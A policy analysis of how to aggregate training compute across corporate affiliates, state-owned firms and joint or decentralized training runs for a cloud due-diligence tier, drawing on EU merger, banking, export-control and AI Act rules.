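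The European Commission's *Case M.7850* (2016) applies two criteria: whether the company decides its own strategy, business plan and budget, and whether the state can coordinate the company's commercial conduct with that of other state companies.

CGN cited a Chinese law against government interference in state companies' legitimate business. It also said it shared no directors with SASAC and that its confidentiality policy kept it from exchanging secrets with other state companies. The Commission answered that the same law let SASAC appoint senior managers, assess them and set their rewards, and that central companies had to submit their yearly investment plans. It also cited, as evidence of coordination, an alliance that CGN and another state nuclear company had joined in 2014 at the government's direction, partly to avoid "unseemly competition" abroad.

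The Commission therefore added together all the energy companies under Central SASAC. In practice it needed only one more, the chemicals group ChemChina, which counted because it also refined oil. It didn't decide whether to include province-owned companies. It approved the deal without conditions, so grouping the companies led only to a review, much as entering a due diligence tier would.

According to Gao (2017), *New Developments concerning SOEs in EU Competition Policy*, the Commission had mostly avoided the question in earlier Chinese cases because the companies were large enough to need review anyway. In one case, it found that it couldn't settle the question without statements and evidence from the Chinese government.

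Formal law doesn't settle the question either. The COMESA Competition Commission, which reviews mergers for a group of African countries, described Chinese law in a 2020 decision on ChemChina as prohibiting SASAC from interfering in the company's independent operation. Scholars disagree about whether the European approach is even-handed. *The anti-competitive effects of state ownership* (Zhang) argues that the CGN decision contradicts the European Commission's treatment of European state companies, while *Nuking Misconceptions* (Riley) maintains that the legal framework is clear and applies regardless of nationality.

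Four years later, in *Case M.9410* (2020), the European Commission reached the opposite result and treated two Saudi companies as separate. The oil company Saudi Aramco, 98.5 percent owned by the state, was buying 70 percent of the chemicals maker SABIC from the Public Investment Fund (PIF), which the state also owned. SABIC's board adopted its own business plan and budget, had no government ministers on it and shared no directors with Aramco. The PIF received only limited information about SABIC's business. The two sides of the deal had also hired separate advisers and bargained hard over the price, which would have been pointless if they were already one business.

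Grouping CGN with its sister companies brought the British deal under EU review. Treating SABIC as separate from Aramco also brought the Saudi deal under review, because a sale within one business isn't a merger. Evidence supports both findings, but the test clearly leaves the decision-maker a lot of discretion.

The Commission's approach would be hard to use for a compute tier. It sent the Saudi companies at least nine requests for information, and a cloud provider has neither the staff nor the legal power to do that. Grouping firms by industry also suits a compute tier less well than it suits competition cases, because a state bank and a state oil company can both train large models.

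### Rules that set a default

US merger notification does not require this inquiry. It groups companies under an ultimate parent, which must be an "entity", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) definition of that term excludes any "foreign state, foreign government, or agency thereof". It also excludes the US government, American states and their agencies. In the rule's example, the same foreign state directly controls two corporations. They are in separate groups, and each is the ultimate parent of whatever it controls.

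A government corporation "engaged in commerce" is an exception, and more recent wording extends the exception to unincorporated bodies. The result therefore depends on how a government holds its shares. Five companies that a ministry owns directly form five groups, but they form one group if the ministry puts them under a single commercial holding company.

It can be hard to tell whether a body is an agency. In the FTC's *Question Regarding State Agencies Under HSR Rule 801.1(a)(2)* (2022), a lawyer argued that a pension corporation was part of a foreign government because a statute had created it to manage public employees' pensions. FTC staff disagreed and treated it as an entity. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a country's money, range from independent managers to parts of the government, according to another inquiry the FTC has published.

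Banking rules take a similar approach, but other ties can still cause firms to be grouped. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Large exposures*, an international standard, caps a bank's lending and other exposure to one borrower at 25 percent of its core capital. Borrowers count as one if one controls the other or if financial trouble at one would probably spread to the other. But companies that the same government controls or supports don't have to be grouped if they "are otherwise not connected".

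Suppose a bank lends 15 percent of its core capital to a state railway and 15 percent to a state airline. Grouped together, the loans would total 30 percent and break the limit. The bank can treat the two companies separately if the state is their only link, but not if the railway owns 60 percent of the airline. The standard gives no reasons for this relief, but without it, banks in countries with many state companies would presumably reach the limit quickly.

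The EU's version, quoted by the Luxembourg regulator CSSF, also lets a bank assess each company directly under a government separately, but each company's group then includes the government. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on connected clients* (2026) keep this option. A compute rule shouldn't include the government in each group. If the government itself used 5×10^25 operations, Hazel's total would rise from 6×10^25 to 1.1×10^26, even if Hazel had nothing to do with the government's computing. A lender has reason to include the government because its financial troubles can spread to its companies, but compute use doesn't spread that way.

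US antidumping law, which penalizes imports sold at unfairly low prices, starts from the opposite presumption. For a country it classes as a nonmarket economy, such as China, the US Department of Commerce (2005) presumes that the government controls every company and assigns them all a single duty rate. An exporter gets its own rate only if it shows that the government does not control its exports, either in law or in fact. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, has approved the presumption.

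Some exporters disprove government control, but Commerce found in 2020 that Pirelli China, the tire maker's Chinese business, had not disproved control in fact, according to the court opinion on FindLaw. Other exporters that qualified for separate treatment got rates based on a zero percent margin.

For compute, this presumption would put nearly every Chinese customer in the top tier, including private companies, while a French or American state laboratory would stay out. But Commerce's focus on who controls a company's exports, the activity the duty applies to, is worth borrowing. A compute rule can likewise depend on who controls a company's computing, regardless of whether the company is independent in other ways.

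### Signs that state firms are working together

A rule that counts state-owned firms as separate customers by default needs a test for when firms that work together should count as one. Five signs could suggest this, but each can mislead.

| Sign | Could wrongly join | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same ministry or agency | A state bank and a state power company | A national laboratory and a provincial company on one project |
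| Shared managers or directors | Two companies with the same fund executive on their boards | Companies that take separate orders from one ministry |
| Joint purchasing | Universities that buy cloud services together for a discount | Partners that buy separately |
| One program or budget | Thousands of projects paid for by the same research fund | A program the government keeps secret |
| Pooled compute | Unrelated scientists who share a national computing service | Partners that exchange data or models but not chips |

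A shared program is the best of the five signs, because it is what the rule is meant to catch. The definition has to require more than a shared budget, or it would treat most of a country's scientists as one customer. Two state bodies could count as one customer if the same office decides what both compute, or if they develop the same models under a common plan. The other four signs would be reasons for a provider to ask questions. Pooled compute is the strongest of these, particularly if the provider sees one job running across two bodies' accounts.

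The test should give the same result whichever government owns the firms. China Mobile and China Telecom are both central state companies, but they compete for customers and develop their own AI models. Grouping by agency would combine them with each other and with dozens of companies in steel, shipping and other industries. The program test would count them separately unless the government had them work on a common project. A provincial company on that project would be counted with them, which answers the question the European Commission left open.

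In Saudi Arabia, the PIF launched the AI company Humain in 2025 and also holds a majority of the telecom company stc. Under the US merger rule, whether Humain and stc form one group could depend on the PIF's legal status. Under the program test, it would depend on whether the PIF or anyone else directs their computing toward a common project. SABIC's computing would not count toward the project's total if SABIC only rented chips for chemistry.

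The US Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. Ownership can be misleading here because a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia National Laboratories, so a provider that traced the shares of the company signing the cloud contract could add Sandia's computing to Honeywell's total. The government's Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, is meant to connect the laboratories' computers and data in a shared AI platform. A provider should add together the cloud computing that several laboratories rent for that platform, but leave out what a laboratory rents for separate climate research. The same distinction would apply to two French public research institutes under one ministry.

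Treating state firms separately by default favors them over private ones. Alder Holdings has to combine its majority-owned companies unless they show that they develop their models independently, while two companies under a state fund start out separate. EU merger law rejects such differences in principle, and a private competitor could fairly complain. But grouping all of a government's firms together would make the tier useless for telling state customers apart. A regulator could reduce the advantage by requiring state firms to declare any shared program when they open an account. It could also name shared programs itself, since it can get information that a provider can't.

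### Counting the four state bodies

The choice of rule changes which of the four fictional bodies enter the tier.

| Rule | Bodies it joins | Joint total | In the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never join state firms | None | None | None |
| Same ministry or agency | Fir and Ginkgo | 8×10^25 | None |
| National government as owner | Fir, Ginkgo and Hazel | 1.4×10^26 | Those three |
| Nation and provinces as one owner | All four | 2.1×10^26 | All four |
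| Shared program, all usage | Hazel and Juniper | 1.3×10^26 | Hazel and Juniper |
| Shared program, its own usage only | Hazel and Juniper | 9×10^25 | None |

Treating the national government as the owner gives the oddest result, because it puts the bank in the tier and leaves out Juniper, which does more of the program's computing than anyone else.

The last two rows differ by the 4×10^25 operations that Hazel and Juniper used for other work. Counting only the program's own usage is more accurate, but a provider generally can't tell which project a job belongs to. A simpler rule would start with everything the two bodies used and let them subtract work they can document as separate. Here, subtracting the other work would lower the total to 9×10^25 and take both bodies out of the tier.

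The rule could also leave out any body that supplies less than, say, a tenth of the program's compute. Otherwise, if Fir lent the program a few engineers and 10^23 operations, counting all its usage would add 5×10^25 operations to the total despite its negligible role.

### Minority stakes and special shares

Governments also hold smaller stakes, and US foreign-investment rules have a separate test for how much of a foreign investor a government owns. *Substantial interest*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), sets the threshold at 49 percent and refers to the "national or subnational governments of a single foreign state" together. On that wording, a national government with 30 percent and two provinces with 10 percent each would together meet the threshold, although none would alone. The test also covers a single government that owns just under half.

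Adding up public stakes helps measure a government's influence. It's less useful for a compute tier that disregards even full state ownership unless there is a shared program. A state that owns all of Ginkgo doesn't bring the bank's compute into anyone else's total, so a 30 percent stake shouldn't either. The US government bought about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 without taking a board seat, and that stake gives a provider no reason to add Intel's compute to the national laboratories' total.

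Special shares, often called golden shares, give a government more power over a company than its investment alone would. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed company took 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary and got the right to appoint one of its three directors. The US government's golden share in U.S. Steel, created in 2025, lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. Neither right by itself lets a government choose what a company computes.

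The answer would change if the special share let the government order the company to work on a state project, or if the company joined one voluntarily. If a private developer with 5×10^25 operations joined a state project alongside Hazel, their joint total would be 1.1×10^26, even if the government owned no shares in the developer.

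## Dividing the compute of a jointly developed model

A joint run is a training run to which two or more independent organizations contribute computing power, money, data or staff. Ownership and control tests wouldn't group these partners together, since only the project links them. The counting rule therefore has to specify how much of the run counts toward each partner's total.

| Form | Example | What a cloud provider would probably see |
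|---|---|---|
| Partners share one cluster | Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing model, 2021 | One account, in one partner's name |
| Partners train in turn | One company pretrains a model and another adds reinforcement learning | Two separate runs, perhaps at different providers |
| A contractor trains for a client | A bank pays an AI company to build its model | Only the contractor |
| A cloud provider invests in the developer | Microsoft and OpenAI | The developer, perhaps paying with credits |
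| Public research consortium | The language model BLOOM, 2022 | A university or public computing center |
| Volunteers train over the internet | Covenant-72B, 2026 | Many small accounts, or none if volunteers own their chips |

One project can involve several kinds of partner. More than 1,000 researchers, coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face, worked on BLOOM, which was trained on a French public supercomputer using roughly 4×10^23 operations.

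### Training over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two practices that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, a developer spreads a run over several computing clusters, though the run may still have only one customer. In decentralized training, a community contributes the computing power, and a run can have dozens of contributors who have never met.

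*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest decentralized pretraining run up to that time. At least 70 participants helped train a 72-billion-parameter language model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join or leave at will. A blockchain network called Bittensor coordinated the work and rewarded useful contributions.

Each participant kept a full copy of the model and trained it for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes. Its software then calculated how the parameters had changed, kept only the largest 64 changes in every block of 4,096, and rounded them to two bits each, which made the data more than 146 times smaller. The software saved the discarded changes and added most of their value back in the next round, so little information was lost.

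Participants uploaded the compressed changes to online storage. A checking program tested whether a sample of the changes improved the model. It penalized participants whose changes helped more with random data than with their assigned data, which suggested copying. The system averaged up to 20 of the best contributions, and all participants updated their copy of the model. The exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips spent roughly 94.5 percent of their time computing.

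A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Here that gives about 4.8×10^23 operations, roughly 1/210 of 10^26. The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023.

The largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). If Nesov's guess of 1.3×10^27 operations for Mythos 5 is right, that model used about 2,700 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. The gap is much smaller for the Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 operations.

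The compute used in decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates, decentralized runs would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. A network as powerful as the volunteer science project Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2×10^25 operations in 100 days. A network with equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's could reach 3×10^27. A fixed threshold of 10^26 lies between these figures, so a decentralized run could cross it without catching up with the frontier.

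Covenant-72B also shows how hard it would be to count contributions. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work in each round and the system used the work of 16.9. Cloud providers would bill for the rejected work too, though it never changed the shared model. The count of 70 participants is based on network identities, which can change hands, so Lidin and colleagues treat it as a minimum. But one person might also hold several identities.

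### Five ways to attribute one run

Suppose three independent companies, Kapok, Larch and Maple, train a model together and use no other computing power. They supply 5×10^25, 4×10^25 and 3×10^25 operations respectively, for a total of 1.2×10^26. Kapok leads the project. Maple pays half the total cost, including part of its partners' cloud bills, and the other two pay a quarter each. Only Maple keeps the finished model's weights, the parameter values needed to run or copy it.

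The table gives each company's total in units of 10^25 operations. The tier starts above 10.

| Attribution rule | Kapok | Larch | Maple | Sum of the totals | In the tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run to every party | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 | All three |
| Whole run to the lead party | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | Kapok |
| Split by compute supplied | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 | None |
| Split by money paid | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 | None |
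| Whole run to whoever controls the weights | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | Maple |

Splitting by compute supplied is the easiest method for a cloud provider, which can simply count what each account used. It also keeps the industry total correct and small partners' counts low. But it lets a group of partners train a model well above the threshold without any of them entering the tier. Two equal partners could use 2×10^26 operations, and ten could use 10^27. Kryś and colleagues list "compute structuring" among the risks of the new training methods, a term that recalls the splitting of bank deposits to avoid a report.

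Dividing the compute also understates what each partner may get. If all three receive a copy of the weights, Larch has the whole model despite supplying only a third of the compute.

Splitting by money makes it harder to hide a rich backer behind several small companies. In the example, Maple would enter the tier if it paid more than five-sixths of the cost. But partners often contribute in kind. A cloud company may provide credits in return for shares, and a university may contribute staff, so someone would have to value these contributions. A charity that paid the entire cost would also be assigned all 1.2×10^26 operations, even if it had no access to the model.

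Counting the whole run toward the lead party gives the regulator one responsible company and counts each operation once. But the partners choose the lead party. They could pick a company already in the tier, so that the joint run brings no new checks, or a small company set up for the project. Larch and Maple would have totals of zero even if they had helped design the model and received copies.

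Control of the weights is a better guide to who could misuse or sell the finished model. But who will control them may not be known until training ends, and sometimes the rule gives no useful answer. The Covenant-72B team released its weights under an open license, so anyone can have them. *Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics chips, helped train a model with 8.6 billion parameters. The training system divides the model among the machines, and no single party ever holds the complete weights.

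If the whole run counts toward every party, adding another partner doesn't lower anyone's total. However, the three companies' totals then add up to 3.6×10^26 operations, three times what they actually used, so a regulator estimating the industry's compute would need to list joint runs separately. This rule is hardest on small partners. If a university contributed 10^23 operations, less than a thousandth of the run, its total would also jump to 1.2×10^26, which might deter it from taking part.

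A minimum share would exempt the university but bring back the incentive to divide the work. If the minimum were 10 percent of the run's compute, eleven equal partners would each supply about 9 percent and all be exempt.

Counting compute according to each partner's role would work better. A due diligence tier could count the whole run toward every party that helps decide how to train the model, or that receives the full weights before any public release. Other contributors would count only the computing they did themselves. Under this rule, the whole run would count toward every Covenant-72B participant, because each kept a full copy of the model during training. That run was far below the threshold, but a much larger one of the same kind could put even its smallest contributors in the tier. In a run like *Agora*'s, the whole run would count only toward the organizers, because no contributor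 holds the complete weights.

The same rule would count a run toward both a contractor and its client, because the client commissions the model and the contractor normally holds the weights while training it. Investing in a developer wouldn't by itself add the developer's runs to a cloud provider's total, but access to the developer's models could. Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, so OpenAI's runs might count toward Microsoft's total if those rights include the weights.

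Full counting also matches the treatment of half-owned ventures suggested earlier. Splitting the compute only when companies cooperate by contract would encourage them to use contracts instead of forming a joint company.

### Who counts as the provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act avoids dividing the compute because its threshold applies to the model. The three partners' model would be far above 10^25 operations however they shared the work. The Act places the legal duties on the model's "provider", which here means whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Renting out the chips does not by itself make a cloud company the model's provider.

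The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this definition to shared work. If a client has a contractor develop a model and then places it on the market, the client is the provider. If several organizations develop a model for a consortium that places it on the market, the coordinator is usually the provider, though the consortium itself might be. The Commission decides case by case.

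In a separate set of answers to common questions, the European Commission explains that the organization training a model may not be the one in charge of it. Deciding who is in charge can involve looking at the contracts, among other things. For Kapok, Larch and Maple, it is probably Kapok if Kapok coordinates the project for the group, but the guidelines have no example of partners who each release a copy under their own name.

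This is fairly close to counting the whole run toward the lead party, but gives the partners less freedom to choose a convenient leader. It suits a law that requires one organization to write the documents and answer questions. It is less suitable for a cloud tier, where the cloud provider may need to check all the partners who can use the model. A model that nobody places on the EU market may also have no provider under the law, even though its training used just as much compute.

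The partners can't leave this until release, however, because the guidelines expect a provider to estimate the total before the main pretraining run and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 operations. The total includes the compute used to produce any weights the partners merge or build on, but not the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation. A partner could therefore contribute answers from a model trained with 3×10^26 operations and add only the compute used to generate them.

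The guidelines show how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, apply from August 2, 2026.

### The one-third test

A company may also further train another company's model without an agreement to work together. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the AI Act doesn't specify who is responsible for the result. The Commission's guidelines treat the modifying company as a new provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

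Suppose the original model took 3×10^25 operations. A company that adds 9×10^24 stays below the limit of 10^25 and doesn't become a provider, but a company that adds 1.2×10^25 does. Because the original was above the systemic-risk threshold, the modified model also counts as having systemic risk, and the new provider takes on the safety duties. For a model without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. For example, it must document the new training data.

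The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. If the limit were a fixed number of operations, the owner of a large model would reach it after training on much less new data than the owner of a small one.

A company that doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it has to use a substitute limit. For a systemic-risk model, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 operations. The company that added 9×10^24 would then become a provider, because its limit would fall from 10^25 to about 3.3×10^24. This gives modifiers a good reason to ask the original developer for the total.

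Even a known figure may be rough, because the guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. An original total reported as 3×10^25 could actually be between 2.1×10^25 and 3.9×10^25, so the true limit could be between 7×10^24 and 1.3×10^25. Both companies in the example fall inside that range.

The test is harder to apply when developers train a model in turn. Suppose Kapok, Larch and Maple worked separately, with Larch continuing from Kapok's model and Maple from Larch's. Larch would add 4×10^25 operations to Kapok's 5×10^25 and clearly become a provider. Maple would add 3×10^25 to a model that had taken 9×10^25, which is exactly a third. The test requires more than a third, so Maple would not become a provider. But if the "original" still means Kapok's model, Maple would have added 60% of the original compute and would become a provider.

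Several small modifications can also add up without making anyone a provider. If three unrelated companies each add 9×10^24 operations in turn to the 3×10^25 model, they account for nearly half the final total, but none of them passes the test. The first developer may not know the final version exists, and nobody else has to document it under the test.

Critics have raised a more basic objection, that compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* warns that some modifications can substantially change a model's behavior and risks with little compute. For example, a short fine-tuning run can be enough to remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) adds that the guidelines never clearly define an AI model, so it is unclear when a modified model counts as new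 and who its provider is.

Hacker and Holweg (2026) are more sympathetic to compute thresholds in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. They call both the thresholds and the alternatives crude, and propose a hybrid test for modifications. They also expect companies to arrange their contracts to avoid becoming providers, and think companies should. That is sensible advice for a company, but it shows why a counting rule shouldn't depend too heavily on what partners call each other in a contract.

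One alternative is to measure the change in behavior directly. A report published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre discusses comparing a model's abilities or individual answers before and after a modification, though it finds that choosing a threshold is difficult. A cloud provider would need access to both versions of the model to make this comparison.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) includes another option, in which the original developer would vet anyone who wanted to fine-tune its model with more than a set amount of compute. This would be a kind of due diligence tier run by the original developer. It could work where customers fine-tune the model through that developer's online service, because the developer keeps the weights and sees every job. It would not affect people who have already downloaded the model.

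For a cloud tier, it seems fairer to count only the compute that an independent modifier used itself. Otherwise, a student who fine-tuned a large open model for an afternoon could enter the top tier. The one-third test would also keep the student out of that tier, but the provider would need to know how much compute was used to train the original model, and it may have had no part in that training.

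### Joint developers under US state law

California's SB 53 has no rule for joint runs. Its test for a frontier developer counts only the compute the developer itself has used or intends to use. If Kapok, Larch and Maple formed a company to do the training, that company would be covered. If they worked together only by contract, their model would still be a frontier model, but on a literal reading it would have no frontier developer, because none of them supplied more than 5×10^25 operations. A court might treat the three as one person, though the definition doesn't clearly require that.

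The same gap appears when a company builds on another's weights. Suppose Kapok downloads an open model that took 9×10^25 operations to train and adds 2×10^25 of its own. The total is 1.1×10^26, enough for a frontier model, but neither developer used that much on its own. Kapok wouldn't become a provider under the EU test either, since it added less than a third of the original compute. The original developer would still have EU duties for its own model, which was far above 10^25.

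Under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, if a developer transferred all its rights to a frontier model, the recipient became the responsible developer. The bill also exempted universities to the extent that they were doing academic research, which would have helped many members of a public consortium. New York has since amended the law to resemble California's, and Illinois has a similar law, so both states may share California's gap for partners who work by contract.

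California's vetoed SB 1047 defined a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which would probably have covered the three partners even without a joint company. A compute tier could use the same phrase to cover partners who publish partially trained weights so that the next partner can download them and continue the run.

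## What a provider must find out about a customer's affiliates

Provider P bills Alder Labs and Birch separately, and neither bill shows that the two companies have the same majority owner. P can learn this only from the customers, outside records or signs in its own systems. A rule for grouping companies should therefore depend on facts that P can get from at least one of these sources.

### From a contract to a group

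P starts by identifying the company that signed the contract. P needs the company's country and registration number as well as its name, because unrelated companies in different countries can share a name. If Birch had bought its capacity through a reseller, P's records might show only the reseller.

P then traces ownership upward until it reaches a company that has no majority owner. This takes one step for Birch, but a longer chain may include a company registered somewhere that doesn't disclose shareholders. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, doesn't ask for owners' names when a company is formed, and the Cayman Islands don't publish shareholder lists. Even a complete chain can be misleading. *For Compliance Teams* (Kenyon, 2026) cites a CBS News report that Nvidia sells advanced chips to companies that look American-owned but are Chinese-controlled.

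Next, P looks for sister companies among its other customers. A provider with 100,000 business customers has about 5 billion possible pairs, too many to investigate individually. Instead, it can record each customer's top company and sort the list by it. Sorting fails if P's staff enter the same parent as "Alder Holdings" for one customer and "Alder Group" for another, which is a good reason to use registration numbers for parents too.

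Matching customers by address is less reliable. A single office building in Wilmington, Delaware, is the registered address of more than 250,000 companies. The Entity List includes some addresses without company names, but the Affiliates Rule (Federal Register, 2025) does not extend restrictions to a company just because its owner operates at one of them, since the address may belong to a firm that provides registered offices. Shared managers are a better sign of affiliation. BIS tells exporters to be suspicious of a new customer that shares senior or technical leaders with a listed company, especially if the customer orders what the listed company used to buy.

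Once P has identified a group, it should record the members, the evidence and the date. It should also record what it couldn't find out, because a customer with no parent should be treated differently from one whose parent is unknown.

P doesn't have to take on the heavy burden of doing all this for every customer. Suppose P traces ownership only for customers that use more than 10^24 operations a year, one percent of the threshold. A group that exceeded the threshold could then escape notice only by dividing its work among more than 100 companies that each stayed below that level. At the rates used earlier, 10^24 operations would take about 148 H100s running continuously for a year and cost roughly $3 million. P can reasonably ask a customer that spends this much to fill in a form about its owners.

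### What the records hold

Britain has one of the most useful public registers. Anyone can look up for free who holds more than 25 percent of a British company's shares or votes, or controls it in other ways. But the register gives holdings in bands, and the lowest runs from just over 25 percent up to and including 50 percent. It would therefore show Alder's stake in Cedar, but not whether it met a test of "50 percent or more". For that, P would have to check the list of shareholders that private companies file separately.

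Other countries' registers of beneficial owners are harder to use. The EU's top court ended general public access in November 2022, on privacy grounds. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a "legitimate interest", and member states had until July 10, 2026 to put most of these access rules into law. Companies checking a business partner count only if they want to avoid a link to money laundering or terrorist financing, so a cloud provider adding up a group's compute wouldn't obviously qualify.

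In the United States, the Treasury's 2025 exemption for domestic companies covers more than 99 percent of the companies that would otherwise have had to report their owners. Foreign companies registered to do business there must still report, but they don't have to name American owners. The exemption has a limited effect on compute tiers because the law had already exempted companies with more than 20 full-time US employees, over $5 million in US sales and a US office, which would have included most large AI developers. Also, only government agencies and, with the customer's consent, banks could search the database, so cloud providers would never have had access.

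These registers were also designed to identify people, so if no individual owns a quarter of Alder Holdings or controls it, a register of beneficial owners may not show that Alder Labs and Birch are part of the same group.

The legal entity identifier is closer to what a compute tier needs, because its public record can name a company's direct and ultimate parents. It is a 20-character code that companies obtain mainly to trade in financial markets. Close to three million companies and funds have one, while the largest public databases list more than 200 million companies. Well under a tenth of the records name a parent that has its own code. Most of the others give a reason for not naming a parent, for instance that the owners are individuals or that the information isn't public.

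The identifier uses the accounting test, so one company is another's parent if it includes the other in its consolidated accounts. Birch's record would list Alder Holdings as its parent, and Elm's might too, even though Alder owns no shares in it. Cedar's would probably list neither owner, because the partners in a 50-50 venture usually don't consolidate it. The record also shows whether the organization that issued the identifier checked the parent against documents or relied on the company's own statement.

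The table is based on the assumptions that the Alder companies are all British, that each has an identifier, and that Alder's contracts with Elm require Alder to consolidate Elm.

| Source | Alder Labs | Birch | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name on the contract | Suggests a tie | No | No | No |
| British control register | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not the exact stake | Only if it records the contractual control |
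| Identifier's parent record | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Register naming only individuals | Only through a shared individual | Same | Same | Same |
| Signed statement about shares only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signed statement about shares and contracts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the companies were registered in Delaware instead, the company register would show none of the four ties. Of the sources in the table, only a truthful statement reveals all four without a further search. P's own records might show that Alder Labs and Birch share engineers or a payment account, but P would have no such records for Cedar and Elm, which use provider Q.

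### How much ignorance the law excuses

P could miss a link despite following every step, or because it never looked. Whether P has broken the rule depends on the legal standard, and US export controls contain several.

The strictest standard imposes liability regardless of knowledge. Under the suspended Affiliates Rule, an exporter that sold without a license to a company half owned by listed parties could face penalties even if it didn't know about the owners. The Federal Register text describes an "affirmative duty" to determine who owns the other parties to a sale.

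A knowledge standard is more forgiving, but it covers more than actual knowledge. NYU's compliance blog quotes the export-control definition, which has included "awareness of a high probability" that something is true since 1996. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or willfully avoids learning them. In 2004, BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" test and dropping the "high probability" wording. The new definition could have covered a company that failed to notice what others would have noticed. BIS also proposed a safe harbor for exporters, but it adopted neither change.

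Under BIS's know-your-customer guidance, an exporter may rely on what the customer says and has no duty to "go behind" it, unless something looks suspicious or a specific rule says otherwise. If something does look suspicious, the exporter must inquire, and then either find a good explanation, refrain from the sale or take the matter to BIS. BIS also says that what one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge. This would matter at a large cloud provider, where a salesperson may know that Birch belongs to Alder while the compliance department doesn't.

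A bank may rely on a company's own statement of who owns it unless the bank knows of facts that reasonably call the statement into question. The person opening the account can name the owners on a standard certification form, as FinCEN describes, or give the same information in another way. The bank has to verify that the named owners are real people, but not that they own the company. This rule would not suit counting compute, because P needs to know about the ownership tie and has little use for proof of the owners' identities.

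The standards lead to different results if P fails to add Birch's usage to that of Alder Labs.

| What happened | Strict liability | Knowledge | Duty to resolve warning signs | Reliance on a signed statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing suggested a link, and P never asked | Violation | No violation | No violation | No protection |
| Birch signed a false statement, and nothing contradicted it | Violation | No violation | No violation | Protected |
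| Birch signed a false statement, but Alder Labs paid its bills | Violation | Possible violation | Violation if P didn't inquire | Protected only if the rule ignores contrary evidence |
| P told its staff not to ask about owners | Violation | Probable violation | Probable violation | No protection |

Strict liability would be hard to defend for a compute tier because the provider would be answerable for facts that it may have no legal way to obtain. Providers would probably respond by turning away customers with complicated owners. A pure knowledge standard gives the provider little reason to ask about affiliates, which is also a fault of the 2024 Commerce proposal.

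### When the percentage is unknown

The Affiliates Rule included a warning sign for cases where an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a buyer but not how much. BIS said the exporter would have to determine the percentage. If it couldn't, it would need a license whenever a sale to the listed company would need one, unless an exception applied. This warning sign is suspended along with the rest of the rule.

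The license application had to name the listed owners, describe the search and explain why it had failed. If officials found that listed parties owned less than half of the buyer, they would return the application with a note that no license was needed.

A compute tier can't work exactly like the warning sign, because it has no list of suspect owners to start from. If P doesn't know who owns Birch, it doesn't know which group's total to add Birch to. But a customer that used more than, say, 2×10^25 operations in a year and wouldn't identify its owners could still get the same checks as one above 10^26. Birch, at 3×10^25, would then gain nothing by refusing to answer. A company with many small shareholders wouldn't have to list them all. It could just state that nobody owns half of it or controls it by contract.

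### Changes after the contract

Ownership can change the day after P finishes its search. FinCEN doesn't set a fixed schedule for banks to check again. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Customer Due Diligence* (2020), a bank must update its customer information when its monitoring reveals a change that affects the customer's risk, and it may also choose to review the information regularly. Banks watch payments closely, so they have some chance of noticing a new owner. A cloud provider has less chance, because the chips a customer uses run in much the same way before and after a takeover.

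Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, section 744.24, an exporter's duty depends on what it knows "at the time of the transaction", according to Morrison Foerster. An exporter with good reason to believe that a Malaysian data center will serve only local companies doesn't violate this section merely because the operator finds large Chinese customers a year later. The data center's owner or operator is then responsible for obtaining the license for the change of use.

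A change in a customer's ownership may also affect whether an operator needs a license. Suppose an operator rents 1,000 H100s to a Singapore company, and a Chinese group later buys that company. The chips and the contract stay the same, but the data center now provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to a company with a Chinese ultimate parent. Under the rule's wording, the operator seems to need a license from then on. The preamble's sentence on later changes doesn't mention knowledge, though the section's general knowledge test presumably still applies. To be safe, an operator has to track its large customers' ownership for as long as it serves them.

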